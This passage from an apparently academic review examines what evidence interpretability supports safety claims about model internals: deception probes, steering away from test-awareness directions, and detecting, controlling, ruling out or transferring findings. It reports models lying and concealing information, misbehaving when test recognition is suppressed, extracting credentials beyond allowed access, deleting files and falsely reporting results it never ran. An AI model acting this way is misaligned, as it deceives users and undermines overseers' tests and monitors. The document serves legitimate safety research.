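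The proof relies mainly on the second assumption, that no two inputs share an activation. This lets a complicated enough map identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variable and put the result in one coordinate. After a patch, the map can turn the new combination of coordinates into an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer. Because the map does the algorithm's calculations, the match provides very little information about the network.

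Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They trained a small three-layer network on the task with two pairs of objects and measured how often the patched network gave the algorithm's answer. Linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored the variables. But nonlinear maps scored nearly perfectly at every layer. The most complex map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

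The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm with a single variable for the order of the names. Nonlinear maps scored 100% on Pythia models with random weights. They could also match the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, though neither had learned the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to do the task after about 3,000 steps. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

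The exception was one algorithm for the task with two pairs, which copied the first object and then calculated the answer in a single step. Every kind of map scored only about 50% on it. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear map was too small. Geiger and colleagues take the result as a sign that the maps in the theorem are very hard to learn, but this difficulty appeared with only one algorithm in the main experiments.

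### The usual restriction is about geometry

Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps. This makes the test more informative, because a rotation alone can't compute whether two objects are the same. But the test then depends on an assumption about the geometry of the layer's activations, namely that each value of a variable corresponds to a position along one or more directions. If the test fails, the researcher can't tell whether the network lacks the variable or stores it in another form. Observational tools address questions about how a layer arranges its activations.

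Researchers who used probes had the same problem, since limiting a probe's size means assuming that the network stores information in a simple format. Sutter and colleagues say that these researchers never found a principled way to balance simplicity against accuracy, and they don't offer one for alignment maps.

Restricting the maps to linear ones has worked well so far. Geiger and colleagues list successful linear studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and several other tasks, and say that nobody has found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use a nonlinear format, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its length encodes the symbol's place in the sequence. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that one network may contain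 several kinds of vehicle and several formats. If so, no single restriction on the maps will suit every variable.

Even linear maps can create a false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when one direction separates the inputs and an unrelated direction controls the output. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is −3 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and 3 if it is feminine, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is −2 for every singular subject, and it makes the next verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive.

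Patching along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from a sentence about a woman into one about a man moves the activation from $(-3,-2)$ to $(0,1)$, so the verb becomes plural. Patching the other way moves it from $(3,-2)$ to $(0,-5)$, and the verb stays singular. Both results fit an invented rule that women take plural verbs and men take singular ones, although gender has no effect on verbs in this network.

If the first unit were always −1 or 1, the first patch would stop at $(0,-1)$ and the verb would stay singular. A more general linear map could amplify the difference and make the patch work. The 2026 paper proves that such a map exists whenever the inputs are far enough apart along one direction and close enough together within each class. Rotations can also produce false matches, but only under stricter conditions.

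This resembles Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathway, but here the network normally uses the second unit for grammatical number, so the patched activation may look ordinary. Checking for unnatural activations might therefore miss the problem.

Sutter and colleagues found false matches in real models with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia 1B, it produced the invented link between gender and verbs on sentences outside the training set. Their second example is more plausible. An interpretability benchmark had suggested that a model adding two-digit numbers might have a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, patching that variable from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The more flexible map found the variable in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations had failed.

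The success was probably spurious. Deleting the two dimensions that the map used reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random pairs of dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that backups could partly explain why the drop was so small. But they could also use the same signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, so the size of the change seems to come from the map, not the model. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was also at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement, where the model does use the variable, the corresponding directions lined up.

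### Do generalisation and prediction solve the problem?

Geiger and colleagues accept that with unrestricted maps a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. They consider this a useful minimal notion of implementation, since the map gives a researcher control over the network. But they think most of these matches explain very little. A good explanation should help predict what a network will do with new inputs or after further training, and an arbitrary map probably won't.

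This is a good reply to the objection that a map can work like a lookup table. When Sutter and colleagues (2025) trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it scored low. Some evidence also supports the link with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as the same question about prices in a different currency.

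The reply works less well against false matches between two simple directions. The map from gender to verbs worked on new sentences, and in the two-unit example it would work on any sentence with a singular subject. Comparing the invented rule with the unaltered model's behavior is more useful. Under that rule, the model would write "the woman next to the counter are", which a competent model doesn't do.

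That comparison can't settle the case of the carried one, because every correct method of addition predicts the same sums. The model's mistakes might be more informative. If it uses the proposed variable, answers wrong by ten should tend to occur when the variable has the wrong value. Checking for this pattern would apply Harding's third criterion to naturally occurring errors. Llama makes few mistakes with two-digit sums, though, so the test would need harder sums.

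*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a different safeguard, which limits how much its linear maps can stretch an activation. This would rule out maps that greatly amplify a weak signal, but not the first patch in the two-unit example, because a rotation doesn't stretch activations.

### Content from structure

Another option is an account of content that doesn't depend only on causal role. According to structural theories, internal states represent things because the relations between the states correspond to relations between the things, much as distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground. In the 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland developed state-space semantics, a version for neural networks in which a state's content depends on its position in activation space relative to other states. If Churchland is right, RSA and CKA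 measure something close to content.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that the theory assumes what it is supposed to explain. We can't say that states in two brains have the same position unless we first know that the dimensions of the two spaces stand for the same properties, and that is a claim about content.

Churchland replied in 1998 that one can compare the distances between states without matching any dimensions. He drew on experiments by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who had trained networks to classify colours from differently encoded inputs and found that the networks arranged the colours in similar ways. RSA follows the same principle.

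This answers the objection about dimensions, but distances still don't fully determine content. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the seven points were evenly spaced, moving every label forward by a day would leave the distances between days unchanged, so the distances can't determine which point stands for Monday. Researchers can label the points because they know which input produced each activation, but that is information about what causes each state and isn't part of the structure.

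A layer can also have structure that the network doesn't use, like Braun and colleagues' elephant-shaped hidden activations. In Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a structural correspondence helps fix content only if later processing is sensitive to it and this sensitivity helps explain how the system succeeds at its task, so unused structure doesn't count. Williams and colleagues also describe representation as exploiting correspondences between internal states and the outside world.

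In the days example, a researcher could move the activation for Monday two places around the circle and ask the model which day comes next. An answer of "Thursday" would suggest that later layers depend on the circular arrangement. The researcher needs to know the geometry to choose this edit, and must run it to find out whether the model uses that geometry.

### Which heads matter, and what do they carry?

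*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. In one of its stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. The truck then moves to Juniper Lane. A model that tracks Alice's belief should predict that she would look on Elm Avenue, unless she saw the truck move.

In other prompts, a photographer takes a picture before or after the move, and the question is what the picture shows. A third set uses Python lists. After `b = a.copy()`, `b` keeps its old values when `a` changes, but after `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.

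The researchers patched the attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct one at a time. The main effects came from heads in layers 29 to 35 when two stories differed in whether Alice's belief was out of date, and from heads in layers 36 to 46 when they differed in the correct answer. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects of out-of-date status were similar for beliefs and photographs (a correlation of 0.76) and for beliefs and code (0.87).

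Directions also transferred between tasks. Sahin and colleagues steered 22 of the earlier heads on prompts about beliefs, using directions derived from each task. The photograph directions shifted the gap between the two answers by 23.2 logits, compared with 20.9 for the belief directions and 15.6 for the code directions. Transfer was weaker in other cases. On prompts about photographs, code directions had only 23% of the effect of photograph directions. Still, these interventions suggest that "false belief" is too narrow a description of the content the heads carry.

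In the stories, an out-of-date belief always points to the first location mentioned and an accurate one to the second, so the interventions couldn't rule out that the heads carry the position of the answer. Similarity analysis of the stories couldn't separate the two explanations either, because their predicted similarity tables correlated at 0.996 or higher.

Sahin and colleagues turned to the Python prompts, where they could vary position separately. They calculated the distances between the heads' outputs for 144 programs and compared them with the distances they would expect if the heads carried only one property.

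| Property | Correlation for out-of-date heads | Correlation for answer heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy or second name for the same list | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Which item in the list the question asks about | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Position of that item in the prompt | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Distance of that item from the end | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Correct answer | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The out-of-date heads seemed to distinguish copies from second names, but the two kinds of program also differed in wording. In a second experiment, every program contained both a copy and a second name, and the researchers wrote the copy in three ways. The heads' outputs still reflected whether the question was about the copy, but the correlation fell to 0.29. Position in the prompt now correlated more strongly (0.41), so the similarity analysis couldn't exclude position after all.

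The researchers then patched the out-of-date heads again, this time between pairs of programs with the same answer, in the same position, in prompts of the same length. Patching still moved the model towards the predicted answer, and the effect was about 89% to 99% as large as in pairs where the positions didn't match. The heads' effect therefore doesn't require a difference in the answer's position. The heads may still carry some information about position or wording, and each comparison used only 40 pairs of programs.

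## Which evidence does a safety claim about model internals need?

Sahin and colleagues used both similarity analysis and patching to study what a group of attention heads carries. A safety claim doesn't always need both. Suppose a developer worries that a language model deceives its users, and studies the model's activations to find out. The developer might end up making any of four claims:

- Detection: this signal shows when the model deceives.
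- Control: changing this direction changes how often the model deceives.
- Absence: the model has no mechanism for deceiving its users.
- Transfer: what we found in this model also holds in the next one.

### Detecting deception

A claim that a signal detects deception needs evidence that the two are correlated on the kind of text the detector will screen. A probe's accuracy on new examples of that text is direct evidence. A CKA score doesn't provide this evidence, because it compares whole layers and doesn't separate lies from honest answers. Missed lies and false alarms count against the claim.

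Early results with deception probes looked promising. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but reached 70% to 80% accuracy on models above 7 billion parameters and over 90% on versions trained to reason.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe caught 96% of the deceptive answers in a role-playing test, with a cutoff meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the experiment and found that the released code set the cutoff using the scores of individual tokens, although the method scores an answer by averaging over its tokens. With the cutoff corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

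Suppose such a probe screens 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive. It misses 4 of them at the original rate and 27 at the corrected rate. Either way, it also flags about 1,000 honest answers, so fewer than one in ten flagged answers is deceptive. That may be good enough for choosing which answers to examine more closely, but not for accusing a model of lying.

Cooney and colleagues then tested detectors on two kinds of lie. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. For prompted lies, they told 31 models to lie about trivia they knew. For trained lies, they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to conceal something. One version treats the user as a woman when translating into French but denies knowing the user's gender.

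The statement probe in the table uses Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, which trains on factual statements under honest and deceptive instructions. The follow-up probe uses the activation where the model answers "did you lie in the last message?" The third detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. AUROC is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

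| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The statement probe's AUROC shows that some of its signal remained, although its balanced accuracy suggests that none did. Much of the failure came from the cutoff, which no longer separated the lies from the honest answers.

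The two probes also seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, the statement probe still did no better than chance, while the follow-up probe scored 0.85. The statement probe apparently can't detect this kind of lie at all, whereas training the model to lie weakened the follow-up probe. A fourth detector, a separate language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

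A detector can also succeed by picking up the wording of a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier tests showed that they know them. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916.

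To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They tested role-play directions, which are the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. On Llama and Qwen, the three main role-play directions scored within the range of random directions. The directions did slightly better on Gemma, and one of them clearly beat random directions on Mistral.

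A second kind of direction did better. The researchers asked 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and wrote the same denials into the model's replies to both sets. The difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction for knowing the answer. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

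The choice of layer matters too. One standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on Llama's lies about knowledge, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained the same way on the middle layer ranked the answers well, but still flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's cutoff. When Al Zami and colleagues reset the cutoff to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, none of the six detectors they evaluated caught half of the lies on any model.

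*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive. A developer who plans to screen creative writing with a probe needs to include such writing among the honest examples.

### Does a detector need a causal role?

A deception detector can be useful even if the signal it reads doesn't cause deception, just as a barometer is useful for predicting storms it doesn't cause. The detector works as long as the signal stays correlated with deception, which depends on how the two are related.

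Let $D$ be 1 when a model is in a state that leads to deception and 0 otherwise. Let $S$ be the internal signal that a detector reads, and let $Y$ be the deceptive output. In the first case, the signal is a side effect, so $S=D$ and $Y=D$. In the second, the signal is the only route to the output, so $S=D$ and $Y=S$. In the third, there is another route $R$, so $S=D$, $R=D$ and $Y=\max(S,R)$. The detector is perfect in all three cases because $S$ always equals $Y$. If $S$ stays at 0 in a later version of the model and the other relations still hold, deceptive output stops in the second case but continues undetected in the first and third.

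| | Does the signal detect deception now? | Does raising it cause deception? | Does silencing it stop deception? | What happens if it later stays at 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Yes | No | No | The detector misses every case |
| Only route | Yes | Yes | Yes | The deception stops too |
| One of two routes | Yes | Yes | No | The detector misses every case |

A signal that deception depends on is more stable than one it doesn't depend on, but only if the model has no other way to deceive. Detection and steering can't establish this, since both give the same results whether the model has one way to deceive or two. Researchers can test it by silencing the signal and checking whether the model can still deceive.

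In a real model, the best directions for detecting, steering and silencing a behaviour may also differ. Sadeghi and Becker found such a difference between detecting and steering. A direction that does both well may still fail to silence the behaviour if the model holds the same information elsewhere. Researchers who want to make all three claims about one direction have to test it for each use.

Self-repair can keep the behaviour going after the signal is silenced, which can mislead someone trying to explain the unaltered model. But the result is a useful warning to anyone relying on the signal as a detector, because it shows that the behaviour can occur while the signal is off.

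There may be many such routes. Boxo and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model. This probably overstates the number of separate signals, because the method can count leftover traces of one property as new directions. The finding doesn't show that the model uses any of these directions, but it suggests that removing a single probe direction will often leave plenty of information about deception in place.

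A causal role is also not enough to make a direction a good lie detector. Any direction that a model needs to write grammatical sentences is also needed to lie, but it is equally active in honest answers. The role-play directions are a less extreme example. In a small steering test, Al Zami and colleagues found that steering with these directions made a model less likely to disclose a hidden fact, yet on most models the directions didn't reliably separate a false "I do not know the answer" from a true one.

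A detection claim doesn't need causal evidence if someone keeps checking the detector against new labelled examples. It needs more support when nobody can get such examples. Cooney and colleagues point out that we have none for the case that matters most, a highly capable model lying strategically about its goals. Training a model against a monitor would also make the correlation between the monitor's signal and the behaviour less trustworthy, because the signal could change while the behaviour stayed the same.

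### Control, and the suppression of test awareness

A control claim is about what an edit would do, so it needs evidence from an intervention. Probes and similarity scores can help researchers choose which directions to edit. The claim fails if random edits of the same size work equally well, or if the effect disappears on other prompts the claim is supposed to cover.

Anthropic has used this kind of experiment to assess its own models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published with that model, says that the model often remarked during safety tests that a scenario looked like a test. The report addresses the worry that the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. If so, the results would be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

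The researchers selected 14 directions that might represent being in a test. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". They obtained the other four by subtracting activations on one prompt from those on another, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from these directions at every token in 100 scenarios where it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself.

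Without steering, the model mentioned the possibility of a test in over 80% of the scenarios and never misbehaved. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made these remarks less common. For some directions, it also led to misbehaviour, usually in 5% of scenarios or fewer and at most in 8% to 9%. Steering by the same amount away from ten random SAE features produced no misbehaviour. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering.

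For the strongest directions, this is good evidence of control. A random direction that caused misbehaviour 8% of the time would cause none in 100 independent scenarios only about once in 4,000 attempts. The weaker effects are harder to judge, because a rate of 1% means misbehaviour in a single scenario.

The effect also depended on the kind of scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few percent. In a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and when steered along some directions, it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

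Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but it can't rule out a less interesting explanation, that the directions also encode something about ethical behaviour. Subtracting them would then be a fat-handed intervention, one that changes several possible causes at once. The prompts used for the four subtracted directions don't mention good or bad conduct, which makes that explanation less likely. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without its usual discussion of the decision, so the steering may also have impaired its reasoning.

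The researchers also tested whether four of the same SAE features predicted which of 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier version were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features did only slightly better than chance. A feature can therefore have a clear effect when someone changes it and still account for little of the ordinary variation in behaviour.

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar experiment on an early version of that model. Steering the model away from directions that represent being tested or monitored moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

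The card also describes a session in which the model lacked the login credentials for a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory. An SAE feature for unsafe and risky code was active as it did so. Suppressing this feature reduced the credential hunting, but so did amplifying it, contrary to the obvious guess. The model worked on the task by ordinary means when the researchers suppressed the feature, and flagged the task as unsafe and refused when they amplified it.

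Anthropic suggests that the feature encodes both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. In some other settings, a moderate push increased the bad behaviour and a stronger push reduced it. An experimenter who tried only one strength could easily get the direction of the effect wrong, so a control claim should give the range of strengths tested.

Observation and intervention agreed better on destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked the model to delete. Steering a previous version of Mythos Preview towards directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. In sessions without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow higher activity along the positive directions and lower activity along the negative ones. Together, these results support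 a role for the directions in ordinary behaviour more strongly than either would alone, because steering tests whether the activity affects the behaviour and the unsteered sessions test whether the pattern occurs without intervention.

Other claims about internal states rely on readings alone. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, concludes that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a separate model to turn activations into short descriptions. In one coding session with no way to run code, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reported simulation results. According to the descriptions, the model "never actually ran it in the session".

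The transcript confirms that the report was false, and the reading of the activations suggests that they encoded this fact. To claim that this encoded information affected what the model wrote, researchers would also have to change the activations and see whether the report changed. The section on internal states in the Mythos 5.1 card doesn't describe such a test.

### Can anyone show that a mechanism is absent?

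Absence is the hardest of the four claims to support. A probe may fail because it assumes the wrong format, and the homomorphic encryption example showed that a network can in principle depend on values that no simple decoder can read. SAEs can miss things too. In one session, descriptions of Mythos Preview's activations referred to a hidden grader at about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for it. Anthropic suspects the SAEs were too limited, perhaps too small to have learned the feature.

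Observation alone can prove that later layers treat two inputs the same way, but only if everything those layers receive is exactly the same for both. A model whose internal state was identical in tests and in real use would therefore behave identically in both. Near-identical states wouldn't guarantee this, because later layers can amplify a small difference. In practice, the inputs differ and so do the activations. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

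Interventions don't solve the problem either. Ablating all known routes to deception shows whether the model can still deceive in the tested scenarios, but an unknown route might be active only in other scenarios. Even if a model misbehaves in 0 of 100 randomly chosen scenarios, its true rate of misbehavior in scenarios of that kind could still be about 3%.

An absence claim is much easier to refute, since one clear case of deception on an ordinary input is enough. Steering the model into deception is less conclusive, because the steering may activate a pathway that no ordinary input uses.

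The most realistic goal for a safety claim about model internals is to give a probability. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. One such claim would be that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control.

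Let $p$ be the probability, before any search, that a model contains some mechanism. Let $s$ be the share of such mechanisms that the search would find, and assume it never gives a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the mechanism is there anyway is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}$$

With $p=10\%$ and $s=90\%$, the probability that the mechanism is present after the search finds nothing is about 1%. If $s$ is only 30%, the probability is about 7%, not much lower than the initial 10%. With $p=50\%$, it is still about 9% even when $s=90\%$. A report that a search found nothing is therefore hard to interpret without both $p$ and $s$.

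Researchers can estimate $s$ by planting mechanisms in copies of a model and counting how many the search finds. But Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity. Confirming that a planted lie is a lie requires showing that the model believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection, so the test tends to include only lies that some method can already detect. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and make its lies easier to find during the test than elsewhere.

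Both problems could lead us to overestimate $s$ for the mechanisms that matter. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors fall far short of the strong hope but could still fulfil the weak one.

### Does a finding transfer to the next model?

Developers release new models often, so carrying findings over from one model to the next would save a lot of work. Similarity evidence, such as matched SAE features or a fitted map between two models' activations, can suggest where to look. But even when two SAEs are trained on the same model with different seeds, their matched features don't always have the same effect. Sadeghi and Becker also found that probes usually kept more of their performance than steering directions did when moved to another model.

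Anthropic compared Mythos Preview before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant, and found that the causal effects of individual features often changed. The researchers therefore couldn't explain a change in behaviour just by showing that a feature had become more or less active. A developer who measured a feature's effect halfway through training would have to measure it again at the end.

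Researchers sometimes hope to transfer a procedure for finding a direction, rather than the direction itself. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt their role-play direction from scratch in each of four models. In three of them, it ranked lies across the benchmark better than probes trained on a single dataset. It failed in Qwen, even after the researchers collected a second set of role-play examples in which Qwen stayed in character far more often.

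Cooney and colleagues also trained new detectors for every model, including each of the 13 trained to conceal something, so the large drop in performance on those models can't come from reusing an old probe. A retrained probe can still fail on a new model, so a developer needs new labelled examples to check it.

In the same study, all four detectors tended to do better on prompted lies when the model was more capable, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71 across models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. It's unclear whether this also holds for trained lies, which the researchers tested on only two closely related base models.

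A transfer claim fails if the same test gives a different result in the new model, so the minimum evidence is a repeat of the original test there. This means checking a detector on lies and honest answers from the new model or, for a control claim, repeating the intervention along with its random baseline. Similarity can narrow down the directions to test, as Li's cosine rule did for features, but Li had first checked that rule against thousands of ablations.

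### Three positions

Some researchers want causal evidence to come first. Millière and Buckner prefer intervention to probing, and Joshi and colleagues object when papers use results from the lower rungs of Pearl's ladder to support claims on higher ones. Requiring causal evidence first is clearly right for control claims and for any claim that a model acts as it does because of some internal state. But requiring it first is too strict for a detector that people can keep checking against known cases.

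Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a more pragmatic view and judges methods by how useful they are on measurable tasks. In the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who include two Google DeepMind researchers, similarly define understanding how a network makes decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. They also warn that simple probes find correlations rather than causal variables, so the distinction between correlation and causation still matters under a practical standard.

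The pragmatic view works well for detection, where researchers can compare two methods on the same examples. If a simple probe catches more lies than a detailed causal account of the model, a developer who needs a monitor should use the probe. The difficulty is choosing the test task, because a score is informative only to the extent that the task resembles the real one. In Cooney and colleagues' experiment, the most useful detector for trained lies was the one that read the model's reasoning, but part of its lead came from how the researchers chose the lies.

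Neither a causal experiment nor a high score on known cases shows that nothing is left to find. Anthropic says that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessment of Mythos 5.1 by hiding its intentions or abilities. Internal evidence can make this harder, but the calculation above still needs an estimate of how often the search would miss a mechanism that the model was hiding.

The table gives the least evidence that each claim needs, and the doubt that would remain even with that evidence.

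| Claim | Minimum evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: this signal shows when the model deceives | Accuracy on new lies and honest answers from the intended setting, with similar wording and a cutoff fixed in advance | The correlation may fail for a new kind of lie, especially if the model can deceive without the signal |
| Control: changing this direction changes the behaviour | A larger effect than random edits of the same size, at several strengths and on varied prompts, with side effects measured | The edit may change other properties too, and the direction may explain little of the model's unedited behaviour |
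| Absence: the model has no such mechanism | A search that finds nothing, with a measured rate of success on planted mechanisms and an estimate of how likely the mechanism was beforehand | Real mechanisms may be harder to find than planted ones |
| Transfer: the finding holds in the next model | The original detection or control test, repeated in the new model | Further training may change the result again |
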